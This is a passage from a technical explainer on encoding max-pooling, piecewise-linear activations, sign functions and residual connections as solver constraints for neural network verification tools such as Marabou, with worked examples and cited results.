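These constraints hold in every phase, so the solver adds them only once. The disjunction becomes d₁ ≤ 0 or … or dₖ ≤ 0. To select input i, the solver lowers the upper bound of dᵢ to 0. Since dᵢ ≥ 0, this forces y = xᵢ. To undo the choice, the solver restores the old bound. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations during the search cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half. It also saves memory, because the solver no longer stores the whole tableau at each split.

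### Inputs that can never win

Many inputs need no phase. Let lₘₐₓ be the largest of the inputs' lower bounds. The output y is at least lₘₐₓ, so an input whose upper bound is at most lₘₐₓ can tie for the maximum but never be the only largest input. Tjeng and colleagues drop every such input. Its inequality y ≥ xᵢ can also be removed, because the remaining constraints imply it.

Take a window of three values with these bounds:

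x₁ in [0, 4], x₂ in [1, 3], x₃ in [−2, 1].

The largest lower bound is 1, from x₂. The upper bound of x₃ is also 1, so x₃ never exceeds x₂ and can be dropped, which leaves y = max(x₁, x₂). If only one input xᵢ remains, the pooling unit is stable and the translator writes y = xᵢ.

Applied literally, the rule can drop every input. Suppose all four inputs come from ReLUs that always output 0, and their lower and upper bounds are all 0. Then every input satisfies uᵢ ≤ lₘₐₓ and is dropped. To prevent this, the translator must keep one input whose lower bound equals lₘₐₓ. The pseudocode in the same paper avoids the problem by dropping an input only if its upper bound is strictly below lₘₐₓ, but this stricter test would keep x₃ in the example.

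The rule also reduces the work of computing bounds, because only inputs that could be the maximum need the slower linear programs. Tjeng and colleagues apply the same idea to the output scores and drop labels that cannot score highest. For digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs, they could eliminate an average of 5.84 labels per image at ε = 0.2, and 2.67 at ε = 0.4 for a network trained for that larger region.

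When pooling directly follows ReLUs, the translator can merge the two steps:

max(ReLU(x₁), …, ReLU(xₖ)) = max(0, x₁, …, xₖ).

Merging the ReLUs into the max-pooling step replaces k ReLUs and a maximum of k inputs with one maximum of k + 1 inputs, where the extra input is the constant 0. This constant makes lₘₐₓ at least 0, so the rule drops every xᵢ that cannot be positive. The merge is valid only if no other layer uses the separate ReLU outputs.

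### One binary variable per input

To write the disjunction in big-M form, Tjeng and colleagues use a binary variable aᵢ for each remaining input:

y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ) for every i, with a₁ + … + aₖ = 1.

Here lᵢ is the lower bound of xᵢ, and Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. Uᵢ − lᵢ is the most that another input can exceed xᵢ by, so it is also the largest value that Marabou's variable dᵢ can take when another input is the maximum.

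In the example, the other input's upper bound is 3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The constants are 3 − 0 = 3 and 4 − 1 = 3, and the encoding is

y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, y ≤ x₁ + 3(1 − a₁), y ≤ x₂ + 3(1 − a₂), a₁ + a₂ = 1.

For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2, the choice a₂ = 1 gives y ≤ 2 and y ≥ 2, so y = 2. The inequality for x₁ becomes y ≤ 3.5 and has no effect. The choice a₁ = 1 fails because it would require both y ≤ 0.5 and y ≥ 2. Neither constant can be smaller, because at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 the correct output is 3, the largest value that y ≤ x₁ + 3 allows, and at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 it is 4, the largest value that y ≤ x₂ + 3 allows. Keeping x₃ would have required a third binary variable with the constant 4 − (−2) = 6.

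To prove the encoding correct, one has to show that it allows no wrong output and excludes no right one.

- No wrong output: the binary variables add up to 1, so exactly one of them is 1, say aⱼ. Then y ≤ xⱼ and y ≥ xⱼ, so y = xⱼ. Since y is also at least as large as every other input, it is the maximum.
- No right output lost: let y be the maximum, choose an input xⱼ that equals it, and set aⱼ = 1 and the other binary variables to 0. The constraints y ≥ xᵢ hold, and so does y ≤ xⱼ. For any other input i, the constraint reads y ≤ xᵢ + Uᵢ − lᵢ. Since xᵢ ≥ lᵢ, the right-hand side is at least Uᵢ. Input j is one of the inputs other than i, so Uᵢ ≥ uⱼ ≥ xⱼ = y, and the constraint holds.

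The second part works for any tied input, so when inputs tie, several settings of the binary variables describe the same behaviour. The first part does not use the constants, so the encoding stays exact even if they are larger than necessary, as with a ReLU. Bunel and colleagues use the largest upper bound of all the inputs, including xᵢ. In the example, this raises the constant for x₁ from 3 to 4 and leaves the one for x₂ at 3.

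### Numbering the inputs in binary

Kouvaros and Lomuscio need fewer binary variables because they number the inputs and write the winner's number in binary. With k inputs this takes log₂ k binary digits, rounded up. For four inputs, two binary variables δ₁ and δ₂ are enough:

- y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, y ≥ x₃, y ≥ x₄
- y ≤ x₁ + M(δ₁ + δ₂)
- y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − δ₁ + δ₂)
- y ≤ x₃ + M(δ₁ + 1 − δ₂)
- y ≤ x₄ + M(1 − δ₁ + 1 − δ₂)

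M is a constant at least as large as any possible gap between the maximum and an input. The expression in each bracket counts the digits in which the chosen number differs from that input's number, so it is 0 for the selected input and at least 1 for every other. The next table shows how much each setting adds to the upper limit for each input.

| δ₁ | δ₂ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
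| 0 | 0 | 0 | M | M | 2M |
| 1 | 0 | M | 0 | 2M | M |
| 0 | 1 | M | 2M | 0 | M |
| 1 | 1 | 2M | M | M | 0 |

The zero in each row forces y to equal the selected input, and the other entries are large enough that the remaining limits have no effect. The proof for one binary variable per input therefore also applies here. It also shows that the translator could replace M in each line with the tighter constant Uᵢ − lᵢ.

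If k is not a power of 2, some settings of the binary variables correspond to no input, and the query must exclude them. With three inputs, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1 selects no input. This setting would switch off all three upper limits, so the output could be anything up to M even when all inputs are 0. The constraint (1 − δ₁) + (1 − δ₂) ≥ 1 rules it out. A 3 by 3 window needs four binary variables, which have 16 settings, so seven must be excluded.

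Dropping an input does not always save a binary variable here. Three inputs need two variables, the same as four, while two inputs need only one. Using fewer variables may not speed up the search, because solving time also depends on how tight the relaxation is.

### A tree of ReLUs

A verifier that accepts only affine layers and ReLUs can still handle max-pooling, because

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

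If a is larger, the ReLU outputs a − b, and adding b gives a. Otherwise it outputs 0, which leaves b. For more inputs, the translator arranges such comparisons like a knockout tournament. With four inputs it writes

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, q = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) + x₄, y = ReLU(p − q) + q.

For the inputs 1, 4, 2 and 3, this gives p = 0 + 4 = 4, q = 0 + 3 = 3 and y = 1 + 3 = 4.

Each comparison eliminates one value, so k inputs need k − 1 comparisons, with one ReLU each. Each round halves the number of values, rounding up, so the tree has ⌈log₂ k⌉ layers of ReLUs. The table compares the size of the encodings for common window sizes, before the translator drops any inputs.

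| Window | Inputs | Binary variables, one per input | Binary variables, numbered inputs | ReLUs in the tree | Layers in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 4 |

Bunel and colleagues needed this rewriting to test Reluplex, which had no max-pooling units. Their formula has an extra ReLU:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l,

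where l is a lower bound on b. Since b − l is never negative, the second ReLU always passes its input through, and adding l gives b again. Its only purpose is to carry b forward. In a strictly layered network, every value must pass through the ReLU layer to reach the next affine layer, whereas a query can simply use the variable b again. The extra ReLU is always stable, but l must be a valid bound. With l = 1 and a = b = 0, the formula would give 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 0.

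The version in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) needs no bound because it carries a value forward as b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). This adds two ReLUs, both unstable if b can take either sign. A verifier already has bounds, so the formula with l suits it better.

The tree has at most k − 1 unstable ReLUs, but the exact number can depend on which inputs are paired. In the example with three inputs, x₃ − x₂ lies between −5 and 0, so if the tree compares x₃ with x₂ first, that ReLU is stable. If it compares x₃ with x₁ first, their difference lies between −6 and 1, so that ReLU is unstable even though x₃ can never affect the output. Dropping x₃ before building the tree avoids this unstable ReLU.

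After a verifier drops the inputs that cannot be the maximum, every remaining upper bound is above every remaining lower bound, so the inputs' separate ranges cannot prove any comparison stable. Bounds on the differences between inputs sometimes prove it. For example, if a = v + 1 and b = v, with v between 0 and 4, the ranges [1, 5] and [0, 4] overlap, but a − b is always 1, so ReLU(a − b) is stable. A verifier can find this by folding the subtraction into the previous layer or by solving a linear program.

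The rewriting can also loosen the bounds on the output. For x₁ in [0, 4] and x₂ in [1, 3], the maximum lies in [1, 4]. Interval arithmetic on ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ adds [0, 3] to [1, 3] and gives [1, 6]. The translator can prevent this by setting the new variable's bounds directly to the range of the maximum.

### The least number of layers

Bakaev and colleagues computed the maximum of five inputs with two hidden layers of ReLUs. This refuted a conjecture by Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella that no ReLU network could compute a maximum in fewer layers than the tree, which needs three hidden layers for five inputs. A computer search in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) extended the result to 12 inputs. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives an explicit identity for six inputs that a reader can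 verify without a computer.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs exactly. One hidden layer is not enough for three or more inputs. Every continuous piecewise-linear function is a sum and difference of maxima of affine functions, so two hidden layers can also compute any function that a ReLU network computes, whatever its depth. The AI system Claude Code rewrote one of the two proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean accepts.

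The building blocks of the construction have the form

max(c, max(a₁, b₁) + … + max(aₘ, bₘ)),

where all the letters stand for linear functions of the inputs. The first layer computes the pairwise maxima, and the second compares their sum with c. Brunck and colleagues add and subtract many such blocks so that they cancel down to the maximum of n inputs, apart from a remainder built from maxima of fewer inputs. The same method handles the remainder, and so on down to the smallest cases.

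This reduction in depth does not help a verifier, because it makes the network enormously wide. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a simpler construction with an explicit formula for its size. For four inputs, it needs 11 ReLUs in the first layer and 314 in the second, while the tree needs only three ReLUs, also in two layers. For nine inputs, it needs 46 ReLUs in the first layer and about 23.7 billion in the second, while the tree needs eight ReLUs in four layers. Smaller constructions may exist. But each unstable ReLU may need a case split, so a verifier can handle an extra layer far more easily than billions of ReLUs.

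The two-layer networks also have less convenient weights than the tree, which multiplies values only by 1 and −1. They need fractions because, according to a theorem of Haase, Hertrich and Loho that Brunck and colleagues cite, no network with whole-number weights can compute the maximum in fewer layers than the tree. One of the proofs divides by n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

### Overlapping windows

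Kouvaros and Lomuscio define max-pooling for windows that do not overlap, but many networks move the window by less than its width. The digit classifier that Ehlers verified with Planet has a pooling layer of 48 units with 16 inputs each, or 768 connections in total, but the previous layer has only 507 values. These sizes fit 4-by-4 windows that move three places at a time. Neighbouring windows would then share a row or a column, and 27 of the values would belong to four windows each.

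Overlap between windows does not change the encodings. Each window has its own output and phases, and a shared value remains a single variable that appears in several maxima. A translator that made an independent copy of the value for each window would turn the query into a relaxation. Suppose y₁ = max(x₁, x₂) and y₂ = max(x₂, x₃), with x₁ = x₃ = 0. In the real network, y₁ and y₂ are equal. With two independent copies of x₂, the query would also allow y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, and the solver could return a false counterexample.

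In the ReLU tree, overlapping windows can share comparisons. For windows (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₂, x₃, x₄), the translator can compute m = max(x₂, x₃) once and then write y₁ = max(x₁, m) and y₂ = max(m, x₄). This takes three ReLUs instead of the four needed for two separate trees.

### Padding

Neural network libraries treat padded positions in max-pooling as minus infinity, so that they are never the maximum. If they were zero, as in a convolution, they would exceed every negative input. The simplest translation leaves the padded positions out, so a window at the border has fewer inputs.

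Suppose the first window holds one padded position and x₁, which lies between −3 and 2. The correct equation is y = x₁, but a translator that pads with zero would write y = max(0, x₁). If the property is y ≥ −1, the real network violates it at x₁ = −3, but the incorrect query has no solution, so the solver reports the property as proved. The error has no effect when pooling follows a ReLU, because no input is then negative, so tests on such networks would not reveal it.

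Replacing minus infinity with a very negative number, such as −10⁹, is mathematically correct but can cause numerical errors in an MILP. If all inputs share one constant M, then M must be at least 10⁹. MILP solvers treat values very close to 1 as 1, so a solver may accept a₁ = 0.999999, and the constraint y ≤ x₁ + M(1 − a₁) then lets y exceed x₁ by 1,000. On a vehicle-collision benchmark whose network contains max-pooling, Bunel and colleagues traced some false counterexamples to large big-M constants. The dropping rule prevents this problem by removing the padded input, provided the translator applies the rule before choosing M.

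## How are leaky ReLU, absolute value and similar functions written?

Unlike max-pooling, most activation functions take a single input, as ReLU does. Many are also piecewise linear, with only a few pieces. A translator can write the continuous ones using ReLUs. Only those with jumps, such as the sign function, need a different method.

### Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. For α between 0 and 1 it is y = max(x, αx), and its disjunction has two phases:

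(y = αx and x ≤ 0) or (y = x and x ≥ 0).

If the bounds satisfy l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, encode it with one binary variable:

y ≥ x, y ≥ αx, y ≤ x − (1 − α)l(1 − a), y ≤ αx + (1 − α)u·a.

When a = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ x, so y = x. The second then requires x ≥ αx, which means x ≥ 0, and the fourth reduces to x ≤ u, which already holds. When a = 0, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ αx, so y = αx. The first then requires x ≤ 0, and the third reduces to x ≥ l.

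Leaky ReLU equals αx + (1 − α)·ReLU(x), so substituting the big-M constraints for ReLU(x) gives the four inequalities above. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses a big-M encoding of leaky ReLU for neural-network controllers.

For α = 0.1, l = −2 and u = 3, the encoding is

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0.1x, y ≤ x + 1.8(1 − a), y ≤ 0.1x + 2.7a.

At x = −1, setting a = 0 gives y = −0.1, while setting a = 1 is infeasible because it requires y ≤ −1 and y ≥ −0.1. At x = 2, setting a = 1 gives y = 2, while setting a = 0 is infeasible because it requires y ≤ 0.2 and y ≥ 2.

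Some networks learn the slope α for negative inputs during training, and it can exceed 1. With α = 2, the function is min(x, 2x) rather than max(x, 2x). At x = −1 its output is −2, which violates y ≥ x, so the encoding above would exclude an output the network can produce. The translator has to check the trained value and reverse the inequalities if α exceeds 1.

### Absolute value

The check of the leaky ReLU encoding used only the fact that 1 − α is positive, so it also works for negative slopes. With α = −1, max(x, αx) is the absolute value, and the inequalities become

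y ≥ x, y ≥ −x, y ≤ x − 2l(1 − a), y ≤ −x + 2u·a.

For l = −2 and u = 3, the last two constraints are y ≤ x + 4(1 − a) and y ≤ −x + 6a. The 4 is necessary because at x = −2 the output is 2, which exceeds x by 4. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses the larger of |l| and |u| in both constraints, which is also exact but raises the 4 to 6.

A translator can also write the absolute value with ReLUs, in two ways:

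|x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first formula contains one ReLU, so it needs at most one split. The second contains two, and their phases form four combinations:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs allowed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | zero | x ≥ 0 | x |
| zero | passes | x ≤ 0 | −x |
| passes | passes | x = 0 | 0 |
| zero | zero | x = 0 | 0 |

The last two rows allow only x = 0, which the first two already cover. A solver that updates its bounds after the first split finds the second ReLU stable and never reaches these rows, as in the two-ReLU network solved by hand earlier. In an MILP, the translator can use the binary variable a for the first ReLU and 1 − a for the second, so it doesn't need a second binary variable.

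Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds than necessary when applied to either formula. For x between −2 and 3, the absolute value lies between 0 and 3, but the first formula gives −3 to 8 and the second gives 0 to 5. As with the maximum, the translator should set the bounds of y directly.

### When an absolute value needs no binary variable

Sometimes a query needs only half of the encoding. Suppose a network's output is |x| − 1 and the property is that the output is positive. A counterexample must satisfy |x| ≤ 1, which is equivalent to the linear inequalities x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1, which need no case split. If the output is 3 − |x| instead, a counterexample must satisfy |x| ≥ 3, so the solver has to consider two cases, x ≥ 3 and x ≤ −3.

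Xu and colleagues derive a rule for optimization from this asymmetry. If |x| has a positive weight in an expression being minimized, the constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ −x are enough, because making y larger than |x| would only increase the expression. If the weight is negative, a larger y would decrease the expression, so the upper limits and the binary variable have to stay. They apply the rule to ReLU networks by writing ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2.

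The saving applies only to the last hidden layer. Earlier units feed the equations that define later units, so their y values must be exact. When a verifier searches for both the minimum and the maximum of an output, each unstable unit in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable in only one of the two searches, which halves the total for that layer. Xu and colleagues extend the benefit to earlier layers by treating each one as the last when computing its bounds. The encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4 per cent compared with a standard MILP.

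### Maxout

A maxout unit computes several affine maps of the same inputs and outputs the largest result. ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value are special cases with two maps, which for ReLU are 0 and x. The translator introduces a variable zᵢ for each map, adds the linear equation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, and then applies any encoding of the maximum to z₁, …, zₖ.

Because the maps share their inputs, one of them can be redundant even when their separate ranges don't show it. Take the maps v, −v and 0.5v, with v between −1 and 1. The third ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so its upper bound exceeds the largest lower bound, −0.5, and the rule for dropping inputs of a max-pooling unit keeps all three maps. But 0.5v is never the only largest value, since v is at least as large when v ≥ 0 and −v is at least as large when v ≤ 0.

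Anderson and colleagues give a test for unnecessary maps. For each map, a linear program computes the largest margin by which it exceeds all the others at any input. If that margin is not positive, the map is unnecessary. For 0.5v, the largest margin is 0, at v = 0. As with tied inputs in max-pooling, the translator must not drop every copy of the same map, so it removes one map at a time and tests again.

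### Clipping

Clipping limits a value from below and above. ReLU6, which designers use in networks for phones, keeps its output between 0 and 6, and hard tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. ReLU6 has three phases:

ReLU6, defined as y = min(max(x, 0), 6), can be written as a disjunction with one case for each linear piece: (y = 0 and x ≤ 0) or (y = x and 0 ≤ x ≤ 6) or (y = 6 and x ≥ 6).

No maxout unit can compute this function. A maximum of affine maps only ever bends upward, and ReLU6 bends downward at 6. But it is the difference of two ReLUs:

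ReLU6(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6).

ReLU6 can be written as y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6). If both ReLUs are zero, then x ≤ 0 and y = 0. If only the first is active, then x lies between 0 and 6 and y = x. If both are active, then x ≥ 6 and y = x − (x − 6) = 6. The second cannot be active alone, because that would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 6. In an MILP with binary variables a₁ and a₂ for the two ReLUs, the constraint a₂ ≤ a₁ rules out this combination before the search begins. Hard tanh can be written similarly, as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

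Bounds on x often remove one or both of ReLU6's splits. If x lies between −2 and 4, the second ReLU is always zero, so ReLU6 is an ordinary ReLU. If x lies between 1 and 5, the translator writes y = x.

A nested formula also works:

ReLU6(x) = 6 − ReLU(6 − ReLU(x)).

The nested formula also has two ReLUs and one impossible combination of active and inactive states, but interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds for it. For x between −2 and 8, the difference formula gives an output range of −2 to 8, while the nested formula gives the exact range, 0 to 6.

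### The rule for p pieces

Suppose a function of one input has p pieces. Piece i is y = sᵢx + cᵢ, and it applies for x between hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ, where h₀ = l and hₚ = u. The disjunction lists the p cases. For an MILP, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, use one binary variable per piece and require that these add up to 1. A standard way to complete the encoding is to give each piece its own copy of the input:

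- a₁ + … + aₚ = 1 and x = x₁ + … + xₚ
- hᵢ₋₁aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ hᵢaᵢ for every i
- y = (s₁x₁ + c₁a₁) + … + (sₚxₚ + cₚaₚ)

If aⱼ = 1, the limits force every other copy to be 0, so x = xⱼ and y = sⱼx + cⱼ. For ReLU6 with x between −2 and 8, this gives

−2a₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6a₂, 6a₃ ≤ x₃ ≤ 8a₃, y = x₂ + 6a₃.

At x = 7 only a₃ = 1 is possible, and the output is 6.

If the function has no jumps, p − 1 ReLUs are also enough, one for each point where the slope changes:

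y = s₁x + c₁ + (s₂ − s₁)·ReLU(x − h₁) + … + (sₚ − sₚ₋₁)·ReLU(x − hₚ₋₁).

This formula produces the rewritings above. For example, the absolute value starts with slope −1 and its slope rises by 2 at zero, so it equals −x + 2·ReLU(x). The ReLUs have 2ᵖ⁻¹ combinations of phases, but only p are needed, because an input above one breakpoint is also above all the earlier ones.

The translator needs a phase only for pieces that overlap the unit's input bounds. For example, a quantized activation function with a four-bit output can have 16 levels and therefore 16 pieces, but if a unit's input range overlaps only three of them, the translator writes only three phases.

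### The sign function

Binarized networks store each weight and activation in a single bit. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, cite savings of up to 58 times in computing time and 32 times in memory. The activation function is the sign function, which outputs 1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 for x < 0. Its two pieces are constant, so it is simpler than ReLU except at zero, where the output jumps.

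The condition x < 0 causes the difficulty. Linear programs and MILPs accept ≤ and ≥ but not strict inequalities, so as Anh-Nguyen and Huchette explain, they can describe only sets that include their own borders. One way out is to allow both outputs at zero. The encoding of Lazarus and Kochenderfer does this. With a = 1 for the positive phase, it reads

y = 2a − 1, l(1 − a) ≤ x ≤ u·a.

At x = 0 both values of a satisfy the constraints. The query is then a relaxation and can produce false counterexamples.

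Anh-Nguyen and Huchette point out that the jumps have measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never land on one. This is less reassuring inside a binarized network, where the sums are whole numbers. If a unit adds 100 values that are each 1 or −1 with equal chance, the sum is exactly zero about 8 per cent of the time. Batch normalization before the sign function usually shifts the jump away from these sums, but the translator cannot assume that it does.

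Amir and colleagues use a tolerance instead. Their extension of Marabou splits into

(y = 1 and x ≥ 0) or (y = −1 and x ≤ −ε),

where ε is a small positive constant. No real input has two outputs now, but inputs between −ε and 0 have none. If the only counterexample gives x = −0.005 and ε is 0.01, the query has no solution and the solver reports a false proof. Amir and colleagues accordingly claim correct answers only for a sufficiently small ε. It must not be too small either, because a solver that works with rounded numbers cannot tell a tiny ε from zero.

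The translation also has to match the network's convention for the sign of 0. Binarized networks usually take it to be 1, but the Sign operator in the ONNX format returns 0, which would add a third phase.

### Integer programming for binarized networks

Whole-number sums also offer an exact solution. Suppose a unit computes x = t₁ + t₂ − t₃, where each t is 1 or −1. The only possible values of x are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so x < 0 means the same as x ≤ −1, and x ≥ 0 the same as x ≥ 1. The encoding is

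y = 2a − 1, −3 + 4a ≤ x ≤ −1 + 4a,

with no tolerance and no ambiguity. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, derive such thresholds for networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and whole-number constants. In the first layer they use the fact that pixels are multiples of 1/255, so a negative sum is never closer to zero than 1/255.

Batch normalization can become part of the threshold. If the unit outputs 1 when 0.5v − 0.8 ≥ 0, the condition is v ≥ 1.6, or v ≥ 2 when v is a whole number.

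The exact encoding is still hard to solve, because its relaxation is weak. Consider two units with the inputs

p = t₁ + t₂ − 1 and q = −t₁ + t₃ − 1.

The first outputs 1 only if t₁ = t₂ = 1, and the second only if t₁ = −1 and t₃ = 1, so they never both output 1. With binary variables a₁ and a₂, this means a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. But the relaxation allows t₁ = 0, t₂ = t₃ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.75, a sum of 1.5.

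Kim and Luedtke search for missing constraints of this kind one layer at a time. They first look for stable units and fix their binary variables. Then they test pairs of units for combinations of outputs that cannot occur. Each test is a small integer program for a single layer, without big-M constraints. They also use binary variables to select the wrong label, so that one program replaces nine for a classifier of the ten digits.

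The experiments tested the method on nine classifiers of handwritten digits with two to four hidden layers, limiting the sum of all pixel changes. The table covers 445 queries, each with a one-hour limit. Times and numbers of subproblems are geometric means.

| Constraints added to the single program | Queries solved | Seconds | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 376 | 211.7 | 9,228 |
| Fixed units | 388 | 40.6 | 78 |
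| Fixed units and pairs | 431 | 25.5 | 7.3 |

The pairs helped most in deeper networks. For the largest network, the average change the method could verify rose from 2.17 without added constraints to 3.88 with both kinds. An older family of constraints, which describes each unit separately as tightly as possible, slightly slowed the search. These networks have at most 1,100 hidden units, so the results are weak evidence about binarized networks of practical size.

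### What Marabou accepts directly

Marabou 2.0 users do not have to write most of these encodings by hand. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) describes a Python interface with a separate function for each type of piecewise-linear constraint. Wu and colleagues list the supported types. Some of these types also work with proof certificates, which record an "unsatisfiable" verdict so that a separate checker can confirm it.

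| Constraint type | Exact SMT search | Proof certificate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, maximum, sign | yes | yes |
| General disjunction of linear constraints | yes | yes |
| Clipping, rounding | yes | no |
| Sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent, softmax, product of two variables | no | no |

Maxout is not on the list, but it can be written as linear equations followed by a maximum. The general disjunction covers any other function with finitely many pieces, though jumps need the same care. A user who needs a certificate for a network with ReLU6 can write each unit as two ReLUs instead of using the clipping constraint. Rounding and clipping mainly support quantized networks, which use whole numbers instead of decimals. When Wu and colleagues wrote, PyTorch could not save such networks in the standard ONNX format, so users had to enter the quantization steps through the Python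 interface.

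## How do residual connections enter the query?

The layers described so far form a chain, in which each layer reads only the output of the one before it. A residual connection adds a second route. It takes the value x that enters a group of layers and adds it to what those layers compute, so the block outputs

y = x + f(x).

The layers in f then only have to learn a correction to x, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNet, an image classifier from 2015, made the design standard.

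In the query, the addition is one linear equation for each output value. It has no phases and adds no disjunction, so Tjeng and colleagues class these shortcuts as linear. The equation is exact if and only if its x is the same variable that feeds f.

### Writing the shortcut

A typical block contains a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution. The addition comes next, and another ReLU follows it. Suppose the second convolution computes 3h₁ − h₂ + 1 at some position, where h₁ and h₂ are ReLU outputs. With the shortcut, the equation becomes

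y₁ = x₁ + 3h₁ − h₂ + 1.

A translator that folds the residual addition into the second convolution adds one term to each output's equation and needs no new variables or equations. Batch normalization inside the branch folds into its convolution as usual. Any case splits come from the ReLUs inside the block and the one after the sum.

Some blocks halve the height and width of the image or increase the number of channels, so x and f(x) no longer have the same shape. The network then usually puts a convolution on the shortcut as well, with a 1 by 1 kernel and the same stride as the branch. In one dimension, with weight 2 and stride 2, this shortcut contributes 2x₁ to the first output and 2x₃ to the second:

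y₁ = 2x₁ + 3h₁ − h₂ + 1.

This is still one affine equation per output. The value x₂ now reaches the output only through the branch.

If every ReLU in the branch is stable under the bounds, the block is affine and the translator can fold it into a single map. For example, adding an identity shortcut to a convolution with kernel (w₁, w₂, w₃) gives a convolution with kernel (w₁, w₂ + 1, w₃).

Other networks concatenate x and f(x) instead of adding them, so the next layer receives the channels of both. Concatenation needs no equation, because the translator lists the existing variables side by side and the next layer's equations use the ones its kernels cover.

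A shortcut can also span an entire network. LinearizeNN, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, contains networks that steer a taxiing aircraft. The property to verify is that the steering output stays close to a given linear function of the inputs, but the specification format could not express a condition relating inputs to outputs. The benchmark's designers therefore added a shortcut that carries the inputs to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that compares the steering output with the linear function. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and several other tools solved all 60 instances.

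### One variable or two

A block with one input and one ReLU is enough to see why x has to be shared:

x in [−1, 1], h = ReLU(x), y = x − h.

If x is negative, then h = 0 and y = x. If x is positive, then h = x and y = 0. The true range of y is therefore −1 to 0.

If we treat the two routes as unrelated, with x between −1 and 1 and h between 0 and 1, the difference x − h lies between −2 and 1. The network can't reach either bound, because it never produces x = −1 with h = 1, which would give −2, or x = 1 with h = 0, which would give 1.

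With x shared, the triangle relaxation is enough to recover the exact range of y = x − h. Its constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ (x + 1)/2. The constraint h ≥ x gives y ≤ 0, and the upper limit on h gives y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1. The solver therefore finds the range −1 to 0 without a split.

Case splits cannot make up for a missing equation. Suppose a translator gives the ReLU its own copy x′ of the input x, with the same bounds but no equation linking the two. The property is y ≤ 0.5, and the real network satisfies it. In the branch x′ ≤ 0, h is 0 and y equals x, so the solver can return x = 1 and x′ = −0.5 as a false counterexample. Every ReLU phase is already fixed in that branch, so further splits cannot remove it.

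Copies are harmless if the query also contains x′ = x. Marabou's preprocessor merges variables it finds to be equal, as Wu and colleagues explain, so it removes the copy before the search starts.

### Bounds on a graph

A correct query can still have poor bounds, because the verifier may not account for the residual connection when computing them. Tjeng and colleagues treat the network as a graph in which each variable points to the variables computed from it. To bound a variable, the verifier collects all the variables that it depends on, then maximizes or minimizes it under the constraints that link them. To save time, the verifier can stop at a set of variables whose bounds it has already computed and treat them as independent. The resulting bound is always valid, and it is the best possible if those variables are independent and the verifier relaxes nothing else.

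Interval arithmetic bounds a layer's output using only the ranges of its immediate inputs. For y = x − h, it treats x and h as independent even though h depends on x, so it gives the loose range −2 to 1. A linear program that also encodes how h depends on x avoids this. In a network without shortcuts, a verifier can restart from the values of any one layer, because everything later depends on the input only through those values. Inside a residual block, it must also keep x, because the shortcut carries x past the layers in between.

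The looseness accumulates with depth. In a chain of eight copies of this block, each computing its input minus the ReLU of its input, the first removes all positive values, so the others change nothing and the true range stays −1 to 0. Interval arithmetic lowers the lower bound by 1 in every block and gives a final range of −9 to 1.

Splitting alone does not make the interval bounds tight either. In the branch x ≥ 0, h equals x, so y is 0. But both x and h range from 0 to 1 there, and subtracting one interval from the other still gives −1 to 1. The verifier has to substitute h = x before it computes the range.

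PyRAT and CORA, two of the tools in the competition, use zonotopes. A zonotope writes every value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x is the symbol e₁. Over this range the ReLU lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so a standard zonotope relaxation is h = e₁/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4, where the new symbol e₂ covers the uncertainty. Subtracting gives

y = e₁/2 − 1/4 − e₂/4,

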